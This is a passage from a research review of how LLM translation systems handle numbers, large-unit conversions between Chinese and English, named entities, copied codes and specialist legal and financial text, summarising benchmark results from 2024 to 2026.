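Large units have the lowest averages in both directions. Formulas average nearly as low, but the into-Chinese test had only 19 of them, so one failure lowers a model's score by more than five points. Fractions are hard partly because Chinese names the denominator first. One translation of "five out of six" kept the English order and came out as six fifths. Another translation rendered "4th place" as a bronze medal.

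The answer lists may make some results look worse than they are. For "between 300 and 500", the list includes four ways of writing 300–500 but no Chinese phrase with the word "between". When Ferrando and colleagues checked by hand the translations marked as failures in their own study, they found that many were valid. Tang and colleagues report no such check.

The models differed far more on large units than their overall averages suggest. The next table gives pass rates in per cent.

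| Model | Large units into Chinese | Large units into English | All types into Chinese | All types into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB 3.3B | 84.4 | 90.8 | 89.1 | 88.6 |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 60.7 | 11.1 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| Tower 7B | 96.5 | 94.9 | 92.8 | 95.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.5 | 57.8 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.3 | 87.3 | 93.4 | 93.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.4 | 82.7 | 93.5 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 94.3 | 82.2 | 95.1 | 91.8 |
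| Qwen2 72B | 97.4 | 96.9 | 95.8 | 94.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 94.9 | 98.9 | 97.2 | 96.2 |

BLOOMZ passed only 11.1% of the large-unit tests when translating into English, which lowers the average for that direction. Without BLOOMZ, the averages are about 84.6% into Chinese and 86.4% into English, so the data don't show that translating into English is harder.

The overall averages weight each type equally, so the 19 formulas count as much as the 693 large units. Weighting by the number of items lowers Llama 3.1 8B's average for translation into Chinese from 93.4% to about 88.6%. The lower figure is probably closer to what a company would see, since Tang and colleagues say the mix of types follows their real business data.

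GLM-4 9B had the best overall averages, 97.2% into Chinese and 96.2% into English. The paper reports that it stayed above 94% on every type, but this is true only for translation into Chinese. Into English, it passed 86.9% of the fractions, 90.6% of the formulas and 91.7% of the special items. The abstract also gives error rates "as high as 20%" for Llama 3.1 8B on large units, but the model failed 25.7% of them into Chinese and 12.7% into English. The 20% may be a rounded average of the two directions (19.2%).

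Larger models were not always better. Llama 3.1 70B scored 16 points higher than the 8B version when translating large units into Chinese, but nearly five points lower when translating them into English, a gap of nine items out of 197. Tang and colleagues also point to its lower pass rates on ratios and formulas into Chinese, but those differences come from five ratios and two formulas, too few to say much about model size. The strongest evidence that size matters little is that GLM-4, with 9 billion parameters, had a higher overall average than models seven or eight times as large.

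Tang and colleagues attribute the errors to LLMs being unable to convert units, and partly to rounding in floating-point arithmetic. Rounding changes the last digits of a number, so it can't explain amounts that are ten times too large. GLM-4 passed 98.9% of the large units when translating into English, so at least some LLMs can convert units. The ability seems to vary with a model's training.

### Reading the size of a number

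A translator has to read an amount correctly before converting it. In *NUMCoT*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested that reading step on its own. They gave seven models random whole numbers of up to a trillion, in either digits or words, and asked them to write each one in the other form. The models, which include Llama 2 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, all date from 2023 or earlier.

One of their examples is 21,600,900, which in English is twenty-one million six hundred thousand nine hundred. Chinese groups the digits in fours, as 2160 and 0900, so the number is written as 2160 wan (ten thousands), then the word for zero because the thousands digit is 0, then 900. The most common errors were in magnitude, such as translating a 6 in the hundred-millions place as six billion, and in the number and position of zeros. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew.

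ChatGPT converted 98.25% of the numbers correctly into English words but only 68% into Chinese words. When converting words to digits, it got every English phrase right but only 61.25% of the Chinese ones. On that task, the models from Chinese companies did better with Chinese words than with English ones. ERNIE-Bot-turbo from Baidu, for example, got 74.75% right from Chinese and 57% from English. Part of a conversion error can therefore come from reading the source, and which source language causes trouble depends on the languages in the training data.

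Xu and colleagues also found that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, made these conversions less accurate. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 100% to 68% when converting English words to digits, and from 61.25% to 45.75% when converting Chinese words to digits. On a separate set of questions about units of measurement, such as how many milligrams there are in 856 grams, the prompting raised ChatGPT's accuracy in English from 48% to 77.33%. Xu and colleagues suggest that written steps help with calculations, but that when a model only has to rewrite a number, they just lengthen the output and create more chances for mistakes.

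### Rules, written steps or code

Large-unit conversion involves both rewriting and calculation, so the results on chain-of-thought prompting do not show how to improve it. Tang and colleagues compared three remedies on the models that did worst on large units.

The simplest was to put conversion rules into the prompt: 1 million is 100 wan, and 1 billion is 10 yi. Another was a chain-of-thought prompt that told the model to translate the numbers first and the sentence afterwards. The remaining remedy corrects a finished translation with code:

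1. An LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, lists the numbers in the source beside their counterparts in the translation, for example "3500 yi" and "35 billion".
2. Two Python packages convert both into digits, here 350,000,000,000 and 35,000,000,000.
3. If the digits differ, the program replaces the number in the translation with the digits from the source.

This combines conversion by rule with a comparison of the numbers afterwards, two of the remedies that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2021 but did not test. The table gives the pass rates on large units in per cent.

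| Model and direction | No remedy | Rules in the prompt | Written steps | Correction by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 7B, into Chinese | 60.7 | 64.1 | 66.8 | 94.8 |
| BLOOMZ 7B, into English | 11.1 | 46.3 | 45.1 | 93.8 |
| Mistral 7B, into Chinese | 44.5 | 48.9 | 50.7 | 93.2 |
| Mistral 7B, into English | 57.8 | 60.1 | 59.7 | 95.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, into Chinese | 74.3 | 76.8 | 80.7 | 95.6 |
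| Llama 3.1 8B, into English | 87.3 | 89.7 | 90.8 | 96.3 |

Except for BLOOMZ translating into English, the rules added two to five percentage points and the written steps added two to seven. Correction by code brought all three models to between 93% and 97%, regardless of how poorly they had done before. For Llama 3.1 8B translating into Chinese, it cut the failure rate from 25.7% to 4.4%.

Code worked best because a program does the arithmetic instead of the model. The LLM only has to find the numbers and pair them up, and the program converts 3500 yi the same way every time. With the rules in its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B corrected one of its three errors in the sentence about the company, but it still gave the revenue of 1000 yi as $1 trillion, although the prompt contained the rule that makes it $100 billion. With written steps, it corrected two. It wrote the revenue correctly as 100,000,000,000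 dollars, noted "1 billion USD" beside it, and then put the correct "100 billion" in the final translation. The written steps therefore did not reliably reflect how the model reached its answer, so they are a poor basis for checking a number.

Correction by code leaves between 4% and 7% of the items wrong, and Tang and colleagues do not say why. The correction can fail if the LLM pairs the wrong numbers, if the packages do not recognise a number's format, or if the translation has dropped a number, which leaves nothing to replace. The corrected text may also contain "350,000,000,000", which is right but hard to read, though a simple function can turn it back into "350 billion".

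Using a better model worked about as well as the best remedy. Without correction, GLM-4 9B correctly converted 94.9% of the large units into Chinese and 98.9% into English. Tang and colleagues did not apply the code correction to GLM-4, so their data do not show whether it would remove the remaining errors or introduce new ones.

### The opposite result for English and German

Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, repeated the comparison for English and German. Both languages group digits by three, so no large-unit conversion arises. Kaye tested how well five open models of at most about 8 billion parameters rewrote numbers, dates and times by the other language's conventions, using 700 sentences from the European Parliament, the European Medicines Agency and news commentary. Each item earned one point for the right value and one for the right format.

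| Method | Average score, per cent |
|---|---|
| Direct translation | 50.3 |
| Rules in the prompt | 53.3 |
| Written steps | 40.2 |
| Correction by code | 26.9 |

Correction by code came last here. Kaye attributes the success of the rules to the fact that formatting means applying conventions, which a prompt can state in full. But the rules gained little over direct translation, and the p-value of 0.0106 missed the significance threshold of 0.0083, which Kaye set because the test made six comparisons. The difference met the threshold in a second run, in which the prompt named British English and the German of Germany. The best model, Qwen3 4B, scored 78.9% with or without the rules.

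Two other problems explain much of the poor result for code. Both versions of SalamandraTA, a translation model, scored below 5% with this method because they kept returning something close to the example sentence in the extraction prompt. Kaye's program also relied on a Python module made for reading dates, whereas Tang and colleagues used packages written for Chinese and English numbers. Qwen3 4B scored 92.2% on numbers when it translated directly into German, and 49.4% after the correction. The score would fall to about 50% if nearly every number lost one of its two points, for instance for the format, but Kaye does not report the points separately. The experiment shows that correction by code can make number translation much worse if the extraction or the conversion is unreliable, but not that a converter written for German numbers would fail.

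Some of the errors changed the value. One model translated "14 Uhr" as 2:30 pm instead of 2 pm, and others dropped the day from a date.

Instructions about numbers can also cause errors. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a prompt for translation into Hindi that allowed Hindi digits in ordinary prose and required the digits 0 to 9 in code, equations and web addresses. The prompt ended with a reminder to use Hindi digits, and the model put them in the code and equations too. When the developers deleted the reminder, their program detected 607 wrong digits, down from 1,012. The average quality score rose only from 96.0 to 96.1.

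Examples in the prompt may work better than rules. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy*, Reddy and colleagues asked models to do sums and give the answers in the number format of the question. A hint that named the decimal and thousands separators made almost no difference, while two worked examples raised accuracy by 20% to 60%. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Kaye tried worked conversions in the prompt.

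### Evidence on newer models

Developers have replaced most of the models in these tests, and general translation scores have risen a good deal since. No pass rate for large units appears to have been published for a leading 2026 model, but some related results suggest what it might be.

The models of 2024 and 2025 still varied greatly in their ability to read Chinese numbers. Reddy and colleagues gave four large models 30 numbers in Chinese characters and asked them to convert each one to ordinary digits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 100% right, GPT-4o 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37% and Llama 3.3 70B 20%. The test was small, used numbers without surrounding text, and only accepted answers that exactly matched the expected string.

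Errors by factors of ten also persist in smaller open models. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, tested recent open models on 1,000 English word problems that stated the quantities in a smaller unit than the answer required. Three systems based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 each solved at least 99.7% of the problems, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B solved 97.1%. Mistral Small 4 solved only 69.9%, and 265 of its 301 wrong answers were off by a factor of exactly ten, a hundred or a thousand. For eleven boards of 330 centimetres each, it gave a total length of 3630 metres instead of 36.3.

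Mistral's typical answer to these problems was 11 tokens long, while the Qwen systems' typical answers were 168 to 205 tokens, long enough to include the working. Atta-Duncan had switched off the reasoning mode of both, so the difference in length comes from how they answer by default. The models differ in other ways too, but the pattern fits Xu and colleagues' finding that written steps help with units of measurement.

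The effect of reasoning on numbers in translation is less clear. Many recent models can "think", or write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and users can often turn this off. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (2025) found about the same general quality with and without thinking for translation from English into ten languages. In tests by Tencent's translation team, reported in *Hy-MT3* (2026), every general model that ran both ways scored higher with thinking. Both results are for the quality of whole translations, not the accuracy of their numbers.

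The reasoning itself often contains mistakes. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) used an LLM judge to mark errors in the reasoning of two open 8B models. The judge flagged at least one error in 72.8% of cases for Qwen3 and 80.1% for Ministral 3. The researchers ask whether these are real errors or the judge is too strict.

Only partial figures are available for other language pairs. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that, in every language it covers, at least 98.6% of the numbers in English maths problems reappeared in the translation. Most numbers in such problems only need copying, so this is weak evidence of how well models convert numbers. The translator may also have written some of the missing numbers as words.

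Translations can get units wrong even where the number names agree. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a Danish version of a law exam question in which a plot of 200 acres later becomes 200 hectares, about two and a half times as large. In a Danish maths problem, 2 miles had become 3 kilometres, which is close but no longer gives the expected answer. *Cultivar* (2026) counts errors in numbers and units separately for Chinese into English, and found them concentrated in the parts of the benchmark adapted to China and the United Kingdom. This suggests that a single pass rate for a language pair may not hold for every country's texts.

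Running the 890 large-unit items from Tang and colleagues through a current model, with and without thinking, would give a first estimate of its error rate. Even if the model made no errors on 890 independent items, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.34%, or one in 300, at 95% confidence. Showing that a model makes no more than one error in 3,900 numbers, the rate needed for a document with 200 numbers, would take about 11,700 items with no errors.

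## Names, identifiers and codes, 2025 to 2026

A translator can usually work out a number from the source text, but many names have an established translation that can't be derived from the words. The European Court of Auditors is the "Europäischer Rechnungshof" in German, and a literal version like "Europäisches Gericht der Prüfer" would leave readers unsure which body it meant. A translation system must either have learned the established name in training or look it up, whereas it only has to copy the product code KX-2.5 in the invented regulation. Researchers have tested looking up and copying separately, and the systems of 2024 and 2025 made many errors in both.

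### Names with an established translation

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, held a contest on names in 2025. To build the test, Conia, Li and colleagues (2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 2*) took names from Wikidata, a public database that gives each person, place or work a fixed ID and lists its names in many languages. They kept only names that differ greatly between languages, such as *The Catcher in the Rye*, which is *Il Giovane Holden* ("Young Holden") in Italian. GPT-4 then wrote a short, simple question about each one, so that the name would be the only difficult part. Native speakers translated the questions into ten languages, and reviewers checked the results. The test set has 49,606 sentences.

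The organisers scored names with Manual Entity Translation Accuracy (M-ETA), which is a pass rate for names:

M-ETA = (1/N) × Σ I(eᵢ ∈ Eᵢ)

N is the number of names in the test, eᵢ is the system's translation of name i, and Eᵢ is the list of translations that the native speakers accepted. I is 1 if the translation is on the list and 0 otherwise. In practice, a program checks whether the translated sentence contains any translation on the list. For a question about the "World of Ice and Fire", the Italian list has "mondo delle Cronache del ghiaccio e del fuoco", so the literal translation "mondo di ghiaccio e fuoco" scores 0. The final ranking used the harmonic mean of M-ETA and COMET, which is low if either score is low.

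Teams could enter with or without the Wikidata ID of the name in each sentence. A system that has the ID can fetch the established translation directly, while one that doesn't must first find the name and work out what it refers to. The table shows scores in per cent from SapienzaNLP's *Entity-Aware Machine Translation Leaderboard*, which the organisers' research group in Rome maintains.

| Team and model | ID supplied | M-ETA | COMET | M-ETA, German | M-ETA, Thai | M-ETA, Chinese |
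|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pingan, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 72B | Yes | 89.1 | 94.7 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 81.3 |
| CHILL, GPT-4o | Yes | 88.5 | 94.7 | 85.2 | 91.5 | 77.8 |
| SALT, lookup and GPT-4o-mini | No | 77.1 | 91.8 | 76.1 | 76.2 | 54.6 |
| SALT, lookup without an LLM | No | 71.7 | 92.5 | 73.8 | 65.6 | 45.3 |
| UAlberta, GPT-4o with a prompt | No | 46.7 | 91.9 | 49.6 | 25.3 | 39.0 |
| HausaNLP, Gemini 1.5 Flash with a prompt | No | 33.6 | 89.3 | 38.2 | 18.8 | 8.5 |

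Developers have since replaced all these models, so the gap between the columns matters more than the individual scores. UAlberta's prompted GPT-4o and SALT's best system have almost the same COMET score (91.9 and 91.8), but SALT's translations contain an accepted name 30 percentage points more often. COMET therefore misses most of the difference, as it did with wrong numbers in the earlier tests. The two scores do correlate across all the systems (Pearson's r = 0.80), because weak systems tend to be weak at both.

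The Chinese results may understate how often systems got the name right. The accepted names are in traditional characters, so the right name in simplified characters is marked wrong. Two teams added a conversion step for this reason.

*SemEval-2025 Task 2* also summarises *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), which tested thirteen models on English into Korean and had people annotate 650 translations for errors. The errors included translating a name word for word, spelling out its English sound in Korean letters, using a different entity's name, and giving only part of the right name. Results varied with the entity's type and how well known it was.

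The test is a limited guide to regulatory translation because its most common names are artworks, books, people, films and television series, and the organisers warn that short questions may not represent technical documents. The translators also had Wikidata's names as hints, so the lists of accepted names probably lean towards Wikidata's, which favours systems that look names up there. Such a lookup would not help with a regulator whose official German name is missing from Wikidata.

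### Looking a name up

Retrieval means finding relevant information in an outside source and adding it to a model's input. A year before the contest, Conia, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs*, applied it to names in a system called KG-MT. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network turns the source sentence into a list of numbers, called a vector. It does the same for the name and description of each entity in the database.
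2. A program picks the three entities whose vectors are closest to the sentence's.
3. The program appends their names in both languages to the sentence, for example "The Catcher in the Rye → Il Giovane Holden".
4. A translation model, which the researchers fine-tuned on sentences with such additions, writes the translation. It also receives the entities' vectors directly.

The descriptions help separate entities that share a name. The researchers trained the retrieval network on pairs of such entities, where only one of the two fits the sentence.

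With Meta's NLLB as the translation model, KG-MT raised M-ETA from 17.9% to 41.1%, compared with 25.3% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Retrieval ranked the right entity first for 85.9% of the sentences and in the top three for 92.1%. When the researchers gave the translation model the correct entity every time instead of the retrieved one, M-ETA rose by only 11.6%. Even if this means percentage points, nearly half of the names were still wrong. These small translation models often left out a name that was in their input.

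SALT had the highest average among the entries that covered all ten languages without supplied IDs. It used a simpler lookup. A program compared stretches of words in the source with a table of names, added any matches to the input of a small version of NLLB, and raised the probability of the tokens in the retrieved name without forcing the model to use them. This version scored 71.7% without any LLM.

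The organisers consider finding and identifying the names to be the main bottleneck, because the best system with IDs led the best one without them by 12 points. A team from Sheffield nearly closed that gap in German, Spanish, French and Italian. In its system, an LLM found the names in the sentence and wrote search queries for Wikidata, and a fine-tuned LLM then chose among the results. It averaged 89.8% across the four languages, compared with 90.3% for Pingan's system, which was given the IDs, and 79.8% for SALT's, which was not. For well-documented names in major European languages, a search can therefore work almost as well as supplying the IDs.

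### When a model ignores the name it is given

Even the ten best systems with supplied IDs got between 11% and 13% of the names wrong. In *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2025) at Samsung Research describe a system that gave GPT-4o the source sentence together with the name in both languages and a short description, both taken from Wikidata. One question was about the song "White Army, Black Baron", whose Korean title means "The Red Army is the strongest". The prompt contained the Korean title, but GPT-4o still translated the English one literally.

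The team therefore added a self-correction step. GPT-4o graded its own translation out of ten, with five points for the name and five for the rest of the sentence, and explained any lost points. It then revised the translation using this feedback. The process stopped at a perfect score or after two rounds, so one sentence could take up to five calls to the model. For the song, GPT-4o's feedback included the missing Korean title as an error, and the revised translation added it.

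On average, though, self-correction did little for names. The table gives averages over the ten languages, calculated from the team's detailed results.

| Version | M-ETA, per cent | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 39.4 | 84.6 |
| With the name supplied | 88.3 | 93.5 |
| With the name and self-correction | 88.5 | 94.7 |

M-ETA rose by 0.5 to 2.0 points in Japanese, Korean, Thai and Turkish and fell slightly in the other six languages. The team's combined score improved mostly because of COMET, and another of the team's examples helps to explain why. A user asks for webcomics similar to a certain title, but the first Korean translation made this a request to recommend that same webcomic as a similar one. The title was already correct, so both versions would pass M-ETA, although only the revised one preserves the user's request.

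Conia and colleagues offer two explanations for the names that remain wrong. Sometimes a system translates a name word for word because the established name looks nothing like the original, and sometimes it uses the right name but doesn't adapt it to the grammar of the sentence. The CHILL team's data give little support to the first explanation. In German, Spanish, French and Italian, names that differed more from the English were, if anything, slightly more often correct, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.21. But the organisers had deliberately chosen names that differ a lot between languages, so there was little variation to correlate.

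Part of the remaining error may also come from the test. The ten best systems with IDs ran on very different models, from GPT-4o to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but their M-ETA scores all fell between 87.3% and 89.1%. The scores would probably vary more if the errors came from models ignoring the names. In some cases, the list of accepted names may not include Wikidata's name, so a system that uses the name it received is marked wrong.

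*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tested nine models on translation from Mandarin into English, with prompts that gave some words a different meaning from the one the models had learned. The models relied more on the supplied meaning when the source word was rare. If names behave like other words, a glossary will work better for obscure names than for familiar ones. A recently renamed agency would be a difficult case, because its old name is common in the training data and its new one is nearly absent.

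### Strings that only need copying

Do-not-translate items have no established translation. Wisniewski and colleagues built a test of 36,000 artificial sentences in English, German, Polish and Ukrainian. It covers nine types of item, including web addresses, e-mail addresses, bank account numbers, social media handles, emojis, and codes that mix letters and digits. If the sentences are spread evenly, there are 1,000 for each type in each language. Eight systems translated the sentences, and only an exact copy of the item counted as a pass.

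EuroLLM 9B had the highest average, 95.9%, followed by Google Translate with 93.3%. The OPUS models averaged only 45.7%. Emojis account for some of the low scores, because some tokenisers cannot represent characters missing from their vocabulary. Others can fall back on spelling out any character in bytes, the units in which computers store text. A rare technical symbol could cause the same problem.

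Every system had difficulty with codes that mix letters and digits, and the best result was 88.5%. At that rate, if errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten codes right in a ten-code parts list is about 30% (0.885^10). Reproducing a code requires no knowledge or arithmetic, but the model has probably never seen that sequence before and must get every character right.

Wisniewski and colleagues also distinguished missing items from altered ones. For each altered item, they counted the single-character edits needed to restore the original. A reader may notice a missing code, but a code with one wrong character looks like any other code. Google Translate made errors in bank account numbers, handles, web addresses and mixed codes. International bank account numbers contain two check digits, so a bank will reject most altered ones, but many product codes have no such protection.

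Real documents give similar results. In *Bridging Language Gaps in Open-Source Documentation with Large-Language-Model Translation*, Adejumo, Johnson and Guizani (2025) had ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in versions since replaced, translate 50 README files from English into German. A README is the introductory page of a software project and mixes prose with commands and links. The prompt told the models to preserve code, links and formatting exactly. The researchers scored the links in each file as follows:

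score = 70 × (links preserved / links in the original) + 30 − min(30, 30 × extra links / links in the original)

An altered link counts both as a lost link and as an extra one. If a file has 20 links and the model alters one, the score is 66.5 + 28.5 = 95. If the model omits the link instead, the score is 96.5. The formula penalizes an altered link more than a missing one, which fits the harm each can do. Claude averaged 93.7 and ChatGPT 89.5, so explicitly instructing them to keep links unchanged did not prevent errors.

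Longer files had lower link scores, with a correlation between file size and score of −0.61 for Claude and −0.70 for ChatGPT. This matters for technical manuals and regulations, which are often much longer than a README. Translating a long document in parts might help, but the researchers did not test this.

They also found that correct translations go out of date. In 20 cases where a large project had accepted a translated README, the English file received a median of 8.5 updates over the next six months and the translation received none. A correctly translated version number can therefore become wrong later.

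Some translation software avoids copying altogether by replacing each protected string with a placeholder before translation and restoring it afterwards.

### The names of AI models

Safety reports and regulations about AI refer to models by names such as GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No published test appears to measure how often translation systems change such names. They resemble the mixed codes in the test by Wisniewski and colleagues, so systems that often alter those codes will probably sometimes alter model names too. However, the names of popular models occur many times in training data, which should make them easier to copy than an artificial code.

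A translation system can corrupt a model name by applying rules that are correct for ordinary text. German uses a decimal comma and spells "sonnet" as "Sonett", so following both rules would turn "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" into "Claude 3,5 Sonett". Dates in model names can be corrupted in the same way. The SapienzaNLP leaderboard lists "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" and "claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022", where the date identifies a specific release. Rewriting 2024-08-06 in the usual German order, as 06.08.2024, would produce a string that no longer identifies any model.

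The names of different models can also be nearly identical, as with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were released a year apart. In the README study, Adejumo and colleagues call the OpenAI model they tested "ChatGPT 4" in the abstract, "ChatGPT-4o" in the method description and "ChatGPT 4.0" in the results. Human authors therefore get these names wrong too. A translator who makes the three consistent has to guess which is right, and a wrong guess would hide the inconsistency from readers who could have asked about it.

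The closest direct evidence comes from tests in which a model reads a user's question and picks the right software tool from a list. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) translated the questions into Korean but kept the list of tools in English. The first draft of the translation spelled the tool names "Chatbot" and "Magnetis" in Korean letters, so they no longer matched the list and no answer could be correct. The translation error would have counted against the model being tested.

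The researchers then adopted a rule based on what a name is for. Names that a program would use to look something up stay in English, including those of tools, brands, products, people, teams and particular venues. Ordinary place names such as Japan and Paris are written in Korean, because a Korean user would write them that way. The same rule suits product codes and model names in a regulation, since readers use them to search catalogues and databases.

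Simpler rules cause problems outside the setting they were written for. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) includes instructions for translators of AI model tests, who must leave proper names, numerals, code and file paths unchanged and keep technical terms in English unless they are sure of the official translation. Leaving numerals unchanged keeps a test question comparable across languages. In the invented regulation, the same rule would keep "1,500.5 kWh" in the German text, where a German reader could misread it. Leaving all proper names unchanged would also rule out the German name "Europäischer Rechnungshof".

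Readers expect the established translation of an agency's name but may also have to search for the original, so translators often give both, with the original in brackets at the first mention.

### Titles and names that a system "corrects"

*Towards English* (2026) evaluates a fine-tuned version of NLLB on legal texts translated from English into Mizo, a language of north-eastern India. In the trusted human translations, 842 names, case numbers and dates appear exactly as in the source. The system copied 814 correctly (96.7%), altered 15 and left out 13. It also preserved 203 of 208 abbreviations. The altered names follow patterns that make them hard to spot, and some look like improvements.

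In one case, the court wrote "Criminal Procedure Code, 1973" and the system changed it to "Code of Criminal Procedure, 1973". The system's version is the statute's proper title, so a reader will find the right law. But the translation no longer shows what the court wrote, which matters if someone quotes the judgment or searches for the phrase. In another case, "District Councils" became "District Council", so a duty that applied to several bodies could seem to apply to one, and a reader could not tell which. The system also changed "Practices" to "Practises" inside a name.

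A likely cause is that the network gives the usual form of a title a higher probability than the form in the source, so it may replace an unusual wording even after reading it correctly. The same could happen to version numbers. If a report names a new version that the model has never seen, the most probable next token might belong to an older, familiar one. The older version would exist and the sentence would read well, so only a comparison with the source would reveal the change. The legal study did not test version numbers, so the point about them is an inference.

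The same risk arises when a source contains a mistake. If a safety report gives a wrong version number, a faithful translation has to repeat it, perhaps with a translator's note, because the reader may need to know what was in the original. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) includes a prompt for a related task, in which models write sentences from facts that are sometimes deliberately false. The model is instructed to treat every fact as authoritative, however implausible, and not to replace any with something it has learned. A translation prompt could use similar wording for names and titles. The experience with README links suggests that this would at best reduce changes, so someone would still have to compare the names in the translation with those in the source.

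## Legal, financial and administrative documents, 2025 to 2026

Most of the 2025 tests of names and codes used short questions or artificial sentences. Contracts, judgments and pension letters mix figures, names and citations with specialist prose. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 tested translation on such text or on deliberately hard examples. They cover general quality far more than numbers and names. Only two counted changed figures or names, one in sentences from Indian court judgments and the other in a single Dutch letter.

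### High scores and missing terms

*HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 systems, from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general and specialist text in Chinese and English. An LLM judge scored the translations from 0 to 100. From Chinese into English, the systems' average scores differed by up to 7.9 points on FLORES-200, a widely used set of short general sentences, and by up to 15.7 points on the specialist text.

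The specialist test has 10,000 pairs of short passages, 833 or 834 from each of 12 domains, which include law, finance and healthcare. To find hard passages, Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate about 85,000 pairs for the specialist knowledge they require (D) and for how difficult they are to translate (F), and list their technical terms. The number of terms relative to the length of the text gave a further score (T), and the hardness of a pair was

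H = 0.4 D + 0.4 F + 0.2 T

Only the hardest pairs in each domain were kept. The difficulty formula does not count figures, so a passage with thirty amounts in plain language may well have been excluded.

Most of the extra spread comes from the weaker systems. From Chinese into English, nine of the 22 systems (some models count twice, with and without thinking) scored between 90.2 and 91.4, so the harder test barely separates the leading ones. From English into Chinese, Microsoft Translator scored 91.1 on the general sentences but only 78.4 on the specialist passages, a drop that a company could not have predicted from the general score.

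The table shows averages over all 22 systems and both directions for six of the domains.

| Domain | Quality score | Listed terms found, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 92.0 | 58.5 |
| Law | 91.9 | 58.6 |
| Healthcare | 90.6 | 61.4 |
| Education | 90.3 | 49.5 |
| Science and technology | 87.7 | 66.1 |
| History | 75.7 | 44.8 |

Legal translations scored 91.9 for quality, while a program found only 58.6% of the listed terms in them. The second figure may overstate the errors, because the program also rejects valid translations that are not on the list, as happened at first with the lists of Ferrando and colleagues. For example, the Chinese legal term *weiyuejin*, the sum that a party owes for breaking a contract, can become "liquidated damages" or "contractual penalty". English law treats the two differently, so the choice sometimes matters, but string matching cannot show when. A match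 is also weak evidence that a term was translated correctly, since the program does not check where in the passage it appears.

The share of legal terms that are wrong depends on how many of the missing 41.4% were translated with valid alternatives. If nine in ten were, about 4% of the terms are wrong. If half were, about 21% are wrong. Checking a few hundred missing terms by hand would narrow this range, as would scoring a second professional translation against the same list. Li and colleagues report neither, though they call the match rate a lower bound.

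Some of their other results suggest that many of the missing terms are harmless because the systems used valid synonyms. Science, which has standard names for most things, has the highest match rate despite a middling quality score. Education uses more everyday vocabulary, with more synonyms, and its match rate is low despite good quality. Quality was 15 points lower on passages with a hardness of 90 to 100 than on those with a hardness of 70 to 80, but the match rate fell by only six points, from 56.5% to 50.1%, so systems miss many listed terms even in passages they translate well. However, synonyms probably do not explain all the missing terms. The strongest systems matched about 64% of the terms and the smaller open ones 40% to 46%, and it is hard to see why small models would use that many more valid synonyms.

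The results do not include a separate score for numbers. The 833 finance pairs would be good for calculating one, since Li and colleagues have published the data and amounts in Chinese financial text often need the large-unit conversion that Tang and colleagues tested.

### Handwritten rules for hard examples

The quality score in this comparison is also open to doubt, because an LLM judge may overlook the same things as the system it grades. In the Last Translation Benchmark, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) replaced general scores with handwritten rules. A contributor enters a text and a correct translation, sees translations from up to ten systems, and writes rules that any correct translation must meet. For the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", the rule for Czech forbids the feminine word for "nurse". An LLM then marks each rule "pass" or "fail",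 and a translation must pass them all.

The organisers accept an example only if the contributor's own translation passes and at most two of the automatic translations pass. A second person who knows both languages reviews it. The September 2026 version has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, with an average of 1.8 rules each.

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed between 37% and 44% of 911 selected text examples, depending on which LLM checked the rules, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed between 28% and 36%. The contributors' translations passed at least 90%. Contributors kept only the examples on which most systems failed, so these results don't measure error rates on ordinary text. Newer models may do better.

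Zouhar and colleagues also had six LLMs grade the same translations in the usual way, from 0 to 100 and without the rules. Five of the six gave GPT-5.6 Sol a higher average than the human translations, although it broke at least one rule in about two thirds of the examples. In a smaller check, bilingual graders who had read the rules gave the human translations 91 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations 68. A different judge model produced the 91.9 for legal text, but it used the same method, so a high score does not rule out serious errors in individual items.

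Few of the examples focus on the items that matter most in a regulation. Two linguists labelled a sample by what makes each example hard, and an LLM labelled the rest. The LLM labelled 258 examples "named entity" and 76 "don't translate". Because examples can have several labels, between 258 and 334 of them, or 7% to 10%, concern names or do-not-translate items. There is no label for numbers. Another 480 examples have the label "conventions", which covers both systems of measurement and customs such as how to address an elderly stranger, and the published counts do not separate the two.

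The published examples that contain numbers mostly test something else:

- A Hindi idiom describes a negligible difference as one "of nineteen-twenty". A good English translation drops the numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept them, and Llama 4 Maverick wrote "19-20 thousand", which turned an idiom into a sum of money.
- "He has 2 electrons. Xe has 54 electrons." is about helium and xenon. A system that takes "He" for a pronoun gets the number right and attaches it to a person.
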